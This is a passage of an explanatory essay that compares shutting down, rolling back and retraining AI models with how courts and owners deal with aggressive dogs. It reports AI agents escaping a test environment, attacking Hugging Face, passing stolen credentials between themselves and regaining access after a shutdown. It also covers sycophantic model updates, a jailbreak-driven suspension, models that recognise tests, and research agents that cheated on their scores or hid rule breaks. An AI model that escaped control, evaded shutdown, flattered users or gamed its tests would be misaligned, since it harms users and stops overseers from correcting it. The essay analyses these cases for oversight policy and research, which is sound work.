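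An earlier stop had reduced the number of attackers without ending the attack. On 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because the agents had not discussed running out of their allotted budgets. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so if this is right, the biggest reduction in the number of attackers was accidental. The remaining agents still collected more of Hugging Face's credentials that afternoon and downloaded its private source code early on 13 July, almost a day after most of the others had stopped.

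Credentials need separate treatment because a password that one agent has found and shared still works for any other agent after the first one stops. A dog cannot pass on its way through a fence to another dog like this. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. Hugging Face had revoked the stolen credentials. Some of the agents still running noticed that they had lost access and reported it to the others.

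A shutdown also has to last. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then fixed the flaw it had found, started a clean replacement server and allowed cyber testing to resume on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. The incident response leaders had not understood how much the agents were cooperating and had treated the incident as a server fault. This was like mending the broken board in Luna's fence and letting her back into the yard.

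Stopping the run on 27 June therefore probably would not have prevented the attack by itself. OpenAI would probably have fixed the server, as it did a week later, and restarted the agents. On 20 July it went further, blocking ExploitGym from running at all and cutting the research environment's outside connections.

### What stopped agents leave behind

A dog can do nothing more to a cyclist once officers take it away, but software that an AI agent leaves on other computers can keep running after the agent is stopped. The agents had put programs on Hugging Face's servers that kept checking for new instructions, and stopping the agents at OpenAI would not have removed those programs. Hugging Face had to clear the affected systems and rebuild the servers itself. The agents had also stored files in an account on another company's service, which OpenAI had to preserve as evidence and then take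 down.

On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left on an internal server and used it to regain administrator access there. They resembled a new wolf pack moving into a vacant territory, except that they did not have to learn how to get in for themselves, because they could use what the first group had left.

A developer shutting down a model also needs to look for related checkpoints. OpenAI had locked its research model's weights by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the model by 25 July. Four days later, it found another checkpoint from the same family still receiving a little traffic. It had overlooked one of its own models for that long while its whole organisation was working on the problem, so developers should be cautious about declaring a shutdown complete. Copies outside a developer's control are even harder to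 find.

### Why shutdown is a form of confinement

The research model still existed after everything OpenAI did in July, so shutting it down was more like holding an animal in a pound to await a decision than killing it. The company moved the model's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. It also set conditions for using models again, including restricted environments, monitoring and review.

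A stopped model is in some ways easier to hold than a dog, because it needs no food or exercise and cannot injure its keeper. But given enough hardware, anyone who obtains the weights could start a thousand instances as easily as one, so security depends on who can access the weights and who is authorized to run them.

A shutdown is reversible, so it should require less evidence than a permanent measure. Dog law similarly lets authorities seize a dog on suspicion but kill it only after a hearing. A developer that stops a harmless model by mistake can restart it the next day. Keeping the weights also lets investigators study what went wrong, which they could not do after deletion.

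### Who can order a shutdown

In each of these cases the developer decided. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill that Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, would allow the government to decide as well. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, and suspend individual accounts. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in rented computing power.

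The Secretary of Homeland Security would have the power to order a shutdown, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could use this power only after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, or sabotaging an instruction to shut down. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

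Once the Secretary gives an order, the company would have to carry it out, preserve the weights and records, tell users how it affects them, and confirm that it has complied, which inspectors would then check. Because the weights must be preserved, the bill provides for confinement and rules out immediate killing. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

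TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill. The bill fits that case poorly, because its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the controlled environment, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in such an environment. The wording may predate the problem, because the sponsor's text is dated 13 July, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed its role. Congress would do well to clarify whether the exclusion still applies once agents leave the test environment, since both the Hugging Face and the Medicare incidents came out of a developer's own testing.

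### Whether a kill switch is practical

Nobody could realistically build a single "kill switch" that could stop any AI system anywhere, because models run on hardware that belongs to many owners in many countries. In the same incident, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own computers. The model's developer could not have stopped that copy, even if ordered to. A universal kill switch would also be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to disable systems that other people rely on.

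The bill would require companies to be able to stop the systems they run themselves, so these objections, which are good ones against a universal switch, don't apply to it. All of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were running for OpenAI, so control over its own systems was enough to stop them. Rep. Lieu's office quotes a supporter who says no law currently guarantees that the leading companies can shut a system down when it causes serious harm or escapes human control. OpenAI's experience gives some support to this concern. The company had large resources and every reason to hurry, but it still took days to halt everything connected with one family of models. In August it was still developing tools to find and stop evaluations across the company by type of agent or task.

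Another supporter quoted by Lieu's office expects, perhaps optimistically, that developers with a working shutdown will release products faster and win customers from their rivals. The stronger argument is that the requirement would burden developers little compared with the harm that a slow shutdown could allow. The requirement would not have been enough in June, because OpenAI's staff chose to let the run continue. The bill would also require companies to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but this would not shorten the weeks before anybody notices.

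### What a shutdown costs the people who use the system

When a court takes away a dog, its owners lose a pet and perhaps a guard, but the people who lose an AI system may have had nothing to do with the incident. OpenAI's research model was an easy case because only a few of the company's staff used it. Stopping a model that thousands of businesses have built into their products would interrupt them all at once, and TechRepublic notes that the bill has raised concerns about continuity for such firms. Some users could also be relying on the model to defend against attacks. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and understand it quickly, and now advises others to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident.

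The disruption caused by a shutdown could also make officials and companies slow to act. If they can only leave a model running or cut off everyone, they will be tempted to wait for certainty, as OpenAI's staff did even when a shutdown would have caused little disruption. The bill is meant to avoid this by having the Secretary consider graduated measures and the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure. A company might slow the model down, disable one of its abilities or suspend it for a time. It might also move dependent work to a backup system or to an earlier version of the model. Using an earlier version would keep the service going if that version does not have the same fault.

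## Rollback: returning to an earlier version, and testing on copies

To roll a model back, a developer must have saved an earlier checkpoint, have evidence that it lacks the fault, and be able to switch every user over to it. Saving the checkpoint is easy, but showing that it lacks the fault is harder, because testers who missed a problem in the new version may have missed it in the old one too.

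Judge Leven had no such option with Luna, because there was no copy of her from before her first attack.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025 OpenAI began rolling back an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, three days after fully releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

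OpenAI updates its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update combined several changes, including one that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

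OpenAI's automated tests mostly gave good results, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries a new version and the company compares their reactions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it felt off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Sycophancy had probably improved HH's results in the A/B test, because people who enjoy flattery return for more.

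OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users immediately complained about the model's flattery. As a joke, one of them suggested opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to restore the earlier version. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. That was fast for a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

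But the version that OpenAI restored, called GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. In August, it released a less flattering default model, GPT-5.

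The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. They do not link most of these cases to a particular version, so the count doesn't show how many a longer rollback would have prevented. Still, the count suggests that OpenAI was too quick to accept the remaining sycophancy in exchange for better coding.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

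A developer can also withdraw a new model while it investigates a problem, leaving older ones available. Anthropic did this in June 2026 under a government order. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations working on cyber defence.

Three days later, U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as the company explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut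 off everyone's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The Straits Times reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

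Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. If those results are right, the suspension did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could still use Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Its comparison also covered only what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5, and a better jailbreak might have got more.

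The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a Fable 5 user's request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable future models and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances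 changed or the company broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story.

Fable 5's return resembles a court giving a dog back on condition that it wears a muzzle. Anthropic describes a fix to a safeguard around the model, and the government can restrict the model again if the safeguard fails.

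### Testing identical copies

An engineer can start any number of instances of an AI system from the same weights and context, change one detail, and see what difference it makes. Earlier tests don't affect later instances, whereas a dog that an expert assesses twice may be more frightened or more used to the room the second time.

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI used comparisons of this kind to explain why its models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, a harmless oddity. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Engineers compared answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

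This did not explain why the model also mentioned goblins when nobody had chosen that personality. The engineers tracked the words during training both with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each case, although the reward applied only with the instructions, so the habit had apparently spread beyond the setting in which the model learned it. Nobody can run a similar check on a dog that bites, because it would require raising the same dog twice.

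Repeated runs can also reveal rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, and about 3 million runs to have the same chance of catching one that occurs once in a million. Yet ChatGPT had so many users in April 2025 that a one-in-a-million fault would have appeared about 500 times a week, even if each user had held only one conversation that week.

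Because all the instances are alike, one correction can reach every instance the developer runs. OpenAI changed one system prompt and then one model, whereas a hundred owners whose dogs share a bad habit each have to train their own dog. But a fault spreads just as easily, and the flattering update had also taken only about a day to reach everyone.

Other companies may also have to act. Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models through a single service, also had to cut off Fable 5 there, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*. A correction does not change copies of the weights that other people hold and run themselves.

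### When a model recognises a test

Tests are useful only if the model behaves in them much as it does in ordinary use. Many tests look artificial. They may involve an invented company, a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave, or a user who never makes a typing mistake. A model that notices such signs might behave better than it would with a real customer, or worse if it treats the situation as an exercise in which nobody can get hurt.

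Running the test more often does not solve this problem, because every copy can pick up the same signs that it is being tested. After 3,000 clean runs, a tester might know only that the model behaves well when a situation looks like a test. A dog may also be calmer in a vet's office than at home, but it doesn't work out what the vet wants to see.

Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying tasks that real users have set, or by releasing a model to a few people first. OpenAI's A/B test of HH involved real users, so the model had no artificial setting to recognise. The result was still misleading because the company was measuring what users liked. A realistic test also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

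### How much evidence removal requires

Since testing rarely settles whether a model is dangerous, a developer often has to act on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that harm will follow if the system stays in service, *H* the amount of harm that removal would prevent, and *C* the cost of removal. Leaving the system in place costs *p* × *H* on average, and removing it costs *C*. Removal is therefore the better choice when

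p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose *H* is 1,000 in some common unit of harm. If killing a dog does 100 units of harm, counting the loss to its owners and to the dog itself, the probability of harm must exceed 10% to justify killing it. If suspending an AI model does only 1 unit, because the developer can soon switch it back on, a probability above 0.1% is enough. The developer should then suspend the model at one-hundredth of the risk that would justify killing the dog.

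Suspending a model does more harm as people come to depend on it. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much this matters.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Probability needed if H is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a dog | 100 | 10% |
| Suspending a model that few people rely on | 1 | 0.1% |
| Suspending a model built into many firms' products | 50 | 5% |
| Suspending a model that essential services need and cannot replace | 200 | 20% |

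In the last row, switching off a model requires a higher probability of harm than killing a dog does, even though the developer can switch the model back on. A longer suspension requires a higher probability. If each day is a loss of 1, a suspension of 19 days is a loss of 19 and requires a probability above 1.9%.

The Fable 5 case shows some of these costs. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift its order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that it had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that a blunt restriction could slow the repair of software flaws and push people towards less transparent workarounds. These costs are real, but Fable 5 had been available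 for only three days, so few firms can have depended on it heavily. Withdrawing a model they had used for years would have been much more disruptive.

A rollback usually disrupts users less than a suspension because they still have a working model. They lose the newer version's improvements, which is why OpenAI stopped at GG. Restricting only some users would also have kept *C* low in the Fable 5 case, but Anthropic had no way to do that when the order arrived.

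The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about *H*, which counts only the harm that removal would prevent. If attackers could get the same help from Opus 4.8, suspending Fable 5 would prevent very little harm. If it prevented 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, at a cost of 1, the required probability would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Anthropic also argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because every safeguard in use has such weaknesses.

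That is a good objection to a general policy of recalling any model with a narrow jailbreak, but it is weaker against a brief suspension while officials check a worrying report. If a mistaken suspension does little harm, it is reasonable to accept that some suspensions will prove unnecessary. But someone who complains about a dog in New York must prove the case at a hearing. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, did not set out the evidence behind his concern, so it was hard for anyone outside the government to judge whether his estimate of the risk was reasonable.

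### Faults that an earlier version shares

The previous version can have a milder form of the same fault, as GG did. Comparing the two versions would have shown that HH was worse, but it would not have made GG safe. OpenAI first saw the goblin habit clearly in GPT-5.1, then found more of it in GPT-5.4 and still more in GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone identified the cause. Going back one version would have reduced the number of goblins but not eliminated them. OpenAI instead added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

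To find a checkpoint without the fault, the developer has to work out when the fault began. The further back the developer goes, the more improvements it loses. An old version may also have security weaknesses that later versions fixed.

A rollback also leaves the training data unchanged. OpenAI found many examples of goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it explains that developers can feed a model's own answers back into later training. A company could therefore withdraw a faulty model and still pass the fault on to the next one through saved answers. Preventing that means cleaning the data and changing the training, as OpenAI did when it removed the reward that favoured creatures.

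### Effects that a rollback cannot reverse

Restoring an earlier model does not undo what the later one did. ChatGPT users who had acted on bad advice from HH still faced the consequences after GG replaced it. Anyone who had learned of a software flaw from Fable 5 would still have known about it after the model was suspended, although Anthropic said it had received no report of a worrying jailbreak leading to harm.

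The difference between repairing the model and repairing the damage is even larger for AI agents that can use other software. Restoring an earlier checkpoint cannot recall an email that an agent has sent or make leaked data private again. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database. Switching to an older version of the assistant would not have recovered the records, and the company would have needed a backup of the database.

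## Retraining: correcting a dangerous system instead of removing it

When every earlier version of a model has the same fault, a rollback cannot remove it, but the developer can still retrain the current version. Dog owners make a comparable choice when they pay for treatment instead of having an aggressive dog killed. The judge who ordered Wally's death doubted that training would work, and research on treated dogs gives his view some support. Many dogs improve, but their owners often have to keep managing the risk.

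### How well treatment works on aggressive dogs

Treatment usually combines new ways of handling the dog with training exercises and, often, medication. The case report *Evaluation of a Young Dog for Escalating Aggression* describes a dog that was aggressive towards its family and strangers. Vets prescribed the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) and a second drug. They also taught the family to trade the dog a treat for whatever it had picked up, so that nobody had to confront it. After six weeks the family estimated that the dog was 25% better, and the vets raised the doses. At about 14 weeks the estimate was 75%, and the dog had not bitten anyone since the previous visit, though the family was still managing it carefully.

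The longest follow-up covers dogs that fight other dogs in the same home. *Intrahousehold Interdog Aggression* (Beaver, 2020) summarises a study by Feltes and colleagues of 217 pairs treated at a behaviour clinic. In 100 pairs (46%), the dogs no longer had to be separated. In another 62 (29%), owners still separated the dogs at risky times or muzzled them. The remaining 55 pairs (25%) had poor outcomes. Owners kept 23 of these pairs permanently apart, rehomed a dog from 8, and had at least one dog euthanized in 24 (11% of all pairs).

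The true share of poor outcomes was probably somewhat lower, because a pair counted as soon as a dog was killed or left the home, but otherwise only after at least six months of follow-up. But owners may be quicker to give up on a dog that bites people. Debra Horwitz, a specialist in veterinary behaviour, gives such dogs a guarded to poor prognosis because they are likely to bite again in similar circumstances. She writes that aggression tends to be "controlled but not cured", and compares treating behavioural disorders to managing diabetes.

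Studies of aggression towards people are mostly shorter. For *Owner‐Directed Canine Aggression in Thailand* (2026), Supanta, Boonhoh and colleagues recruited 80 dogs that had bitten their owners and randomly assigned them to four treatments. All the owners also received advice on handling their dogs.

| Treatment | Dogs analysed | Median aggression score before | Median score after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
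| Placebo | 14 | 2.70 | 2.50 |
| Placebo and a feeding toy | 13 | 2.78 | 2.00 |
| Fluoxetine | 15 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Fluoxetine and a feeding toy | 15 | 2.80 | 1.00 |

Fluoxetine clearly helped, but a dog with a low score may still bite. Owners rated their dog from 0 (no aggression) to 4 (severe and frequent) in five situations, such as grooming or taking away food, and the score is the average. A dog that bit regularly over food (4) but was calm in the other four situations (0) would score 0.8, the same as the median dog on fluoxetine alone. The researchers excluded 23 of the 80 dogs because their owners missed doses, reports or appointments, so the results cover only dogs whose owners kept to the study plan.

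Results from an ordinary clinic were less encouraging. *Owner Personality, Owner-Dog Attachment, and Canine Demographics Influence Treatment Outcomes* (Powell, Stefanovski and colleagues, 2021) followed 131 dogs that visited a behaviour service at the University of Pennsylvania. Over six months the dogs chased less and coped slightly better with being left alone, but no type of aggression changed significantly on average. After three months, 38 of 76 dogs had a lower score for aggression towards strangers, roughly what chance would produce. But many of these dogs had come for other problems and had little aggression to reduce, while every dog in the Thai trial had bitten its owner. A third of the owners had also stopped responding by six months.

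Smaller studies also give mixed results. *Characterization and Treatment of 20 Canine Dominance Aggression Cases* (Uchida, Dodman and colleagues, 1997) reports that 14 of 20 dogs responded to some degree after eight weeks, while the other six did not noticeably improve or became more aggressive. *Behavioral Therapy and Fluoxetine Treatment in Aggressive Dogs* (Odore, Rendini and colleagues, 2020) reports that all eight dogs improved, but the study had no control group, and the dogs took fluoxetine for the whole six months.

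None of these studies measured how many dogs relapsed after treatment ended. Horwitz says recurrence is common in many behaviour problems but gives no rate, and Supanta and colleagues acknowledge that their trial may have been too short to detect relapses.

The number of dogs killed also does not show how often treatment fails. Reisner, Erb and Houpt (1994), in *Risk factors for behavior-related euthanasia among dominant-aggressive dogs*, studied 110 dogs that were aggressive towards their owners. Euthanasia was associated with severe aggression after mild provocation and with a body weight above 18.2 kg. A large dog may therefore be euthanized after the same partial improvement that would save a small one. Other dogs may never get treatment. The Australian study *Mortality Resulting from Undesirable Behaviours in Dogs Aged Three Years and under* found no treatment specified in the veterinary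 records of 82.8% of 1,160 young dogs that died because of their behaviour, though some owners may have tried treatments that their vets did not record.

### How retraining changes a model

A dog trainer can only influence a dog's brain through what the dog experiences, but a developer changes a model's weights directly. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts and writes or selects the answer that the model should give to each. A formula called the loss measures how unlikely the model currently is to give those answers:

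L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

Here θ is the weights, N is the number of examples, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) is the probability that the model gives the wanted answer yᵢ to the prompt xᵢ. The loss falls as the wanted answers become more likely. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step:

new θ = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

The gradient, ∇L(θ), measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and η sets the step size. Reinforcement learning, which was used in the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, uses scores instead of supplied answers. With either method, the developer then tests the new weights to see whether the behaviour has changed.

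Whether retraining fixes a fault depends on the examples. Suppose a model writes secure code except when a prompt mentions a particular company, when it leaves a security hole. If none of the training prompts mention that company, the model already gives the wanted answers. The loss is then close to its minimum and the gradient is close to zero, so training hardly changes the weights and the fault remains.

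Dogs can also learn good behaviour in one setting and lose some of it in another. Stafford and Ward (2003), in *The Success of "In-Clinic" Canine Behavioral Therapy*, surveyed owners whose dogs had stayed at a clinic for about three weeks, usually with fifteen 20-minute training sessions. Owners rated how much of the good behaviour had lasted since the dog came home. The average rating was 6.5 out of 10, and only 18% of owners gave a 9 or 10.

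### Reversing broad misbehaviour with a little training

Some faults in AI models are much easier to train away. In emergent misalignment, developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and it starts behaving badly in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse this, even when the data was unrelated to the misbehaviour. Teaching a dog an unrelated skill, such as fetching, would not be expected to stop it from biting cyclists.

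The proposed explanation is that the bad training strengthens a kind of character the model can already play. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find patterns in them, called features, that correspond to recognisable things such as sarcasm. One feature, which the 2025 paper calls a "toxic persona", controlled emergent misalignment particularly strongly.

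Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this explanation on four open-weight models. They compared each model's features before and after training on bad examples. Features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm had become stronger, while features linked to safety and to being an assistant had become weaker. They then strengthened or weakened single features while the models ran, a technique called steering. This made well-behaved models misbehave at rates of up to 62%, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misbehaviour. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the behaviour.

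A little training can restore good behaviour. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that the change may be shallow. Emergent misalignment comes from narrow training, so someone could probably bring the misalignment back by fine-tuning the repaired model on bad examples.

### Ten faults and automated researchers

Emergent misalignment is one kind of fault, and researchers have usually created it themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to correct ten common faults by retraining small open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The faults included deception, sycophancy, seeking power, making unsupported claims, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

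AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train the target model for about 30 minutes, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could not simply train the target on answers from a stronger model. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

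share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.75 of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the product. An agent could not then get a good score by fixing the fault in some situations and leaving it untouched in others. If a method closed 0.8 of the gap on two tests and none on the third, its ordinary average would be 0.53, but its geometric mean would be 0.

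For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better in almost all comparisons using Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. This is consistent with the loss formula, since training against a single test can improve a model on that test without improving it much elsewhere.

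Later experiments used bigger models. Agents spent a week reducing all ten faults together in models with 32 and 72 billion weights. The agents were optimising the models' Petri scores, so those scores were no longer independent evidence that the improvement was general. In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The retrained model's scores on the ten faults approached those of the version that Anthropic released.

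The study is good evidence that retraining can reduce faults that people have already identified and can measure. But "mitigate" means that a fault became less common, and it can still be dangerous. The check on the models' other abilities was also lenient. A method failed only if a model's score on a general test of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions fell by more than random variation could plausibly explain, so smaller losses could pass. Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic, one of them through its fellowship programme, and the company would benefit if its models could do this work.

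Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the human ideas covered. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

Monitoring found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which the researchers excluded. Some agents built training data that imitated the tests, and others resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. A few concealed a step that broke the rules, such as using test data. A developer relying on automated retraining therefore has to check the agents doing the training as well as the model they produce.

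*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such checks may not be enough. Some safety research requires judgements that are hard to verify, so automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developer would then be confident in a model that was still dangerous, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing faults that fixed tests can measure. But even when a model scores well, somebody still has to judge whether those tests cover the danger that matters.

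### Suppressing a behaviour and removing its cause

A muzzle stops a dog from biting without making it less inclined to bite. *Effectiveness of Canine Aggression Treatment Protocols*, in Clinician's Brief, summarises an owner survey of 963 aggressive dogs in which equipment such as muzzles and anti-bark collars was associated with a lower chance of successful treatment. Owners of the most dangerous dogs are probably the most likely to buy muzzles, so this doesn't prove that muzzles do harm. Fluoxetine goes further than a muzzle because it acts on the dog's brain, but a vet who sees a calm dog on the drug does not know how the dog would behave without it.

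Steering has the same limitation, because it works only while somebody applies it. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so lasts longer, but it can still leave the cause in place. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents, of the kind used to train models, for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The model had apparently learned to represent such characters long before anyone gave it bad examples, and fine-tuning on harmless examples probably makes these representations less active without erasing them. Erasing them could make the model worse at legitimate tasks, such as writing a crime novel.

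Researchers have tried to address the cause by intervening on the features during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses two earlier attempts. The first penalised features associated with misalignment, but by the second pass through the training data the model had become misaligned in a way the penalty did not catch. The second penalised a direction in the activations that corresponded to an unwanted trait, but training produced the same trait along other directions.

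The 2026 paper instead used a hard projection. If *a* is a list of activations and *v* is a direction of length 1 that represents the trait, a projection replaces *a* with

a − (a · v)v

The projection removes the part of the activations along *v*. A penalty only increases the loss when that part is present, so training may keep some of it if doing so reduces the loss elsewhere. A projection can also remove several directions at once. With the projection, the misalignment did not return on the second pass. That is promising, but two passes are a short trial, and the method works only if researchers have found all the directions that matter.

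### What developers can check that dog owners cannot

A dog's keeper has to judge from its behaviour whether treatment has worked. Even warning signs such as growling or stiffening before a bite are behaviours, and the dog may not show them every time. Developers can examine a model's activations as well as its behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the toxic persona feature distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes signalled misalignment before researchers saw any in the models' answers.

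Training a model to suppress the feature could remove this warning, because the trait may reappear in a part of the model that nobody is monitoring. Similarly, an owner who punishes growling may end up with a dog that bites without growling first. It is therefore safer to keep at least one internal measure out of the training and use it only for checking.

Developers can also start again from a saved checkpoint if retraining fails. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try about 150 methods on a fault because each attempt began with the same model. When treatment made some dogs in Uchida and colleagues' study more aggressive, their owners had to accept the result or have the dogs killed.

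Even with both advantages, a model, like a dog, may behave well during an assessment and badly afterwards, especially if it recognises the test. Most of Chen and colleagues' experiments used small models, which were probably less able to recognise tests than the systems developers would most need to retrain.

### When to return a retrained model to service

Before putting a retrained model back into service, a developer needs to know how likely a model with the fault merely suppressed would be to pass the same tests. Let *s* be the probability, before testing, that retraining only suppressed the fault, and let *q* be the chance that a model with a suppressed fault passes. If a properly repaired model always passes, the probability that a model which has passed still has the fault is

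sq / (sq + 1 − s)

Suppose *s* is 30%. If a suppressed fault would escape the tests 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 28%. If it would escape them 5% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why many easy tests can be less useful than a few that would probably expose a suppressed fault.

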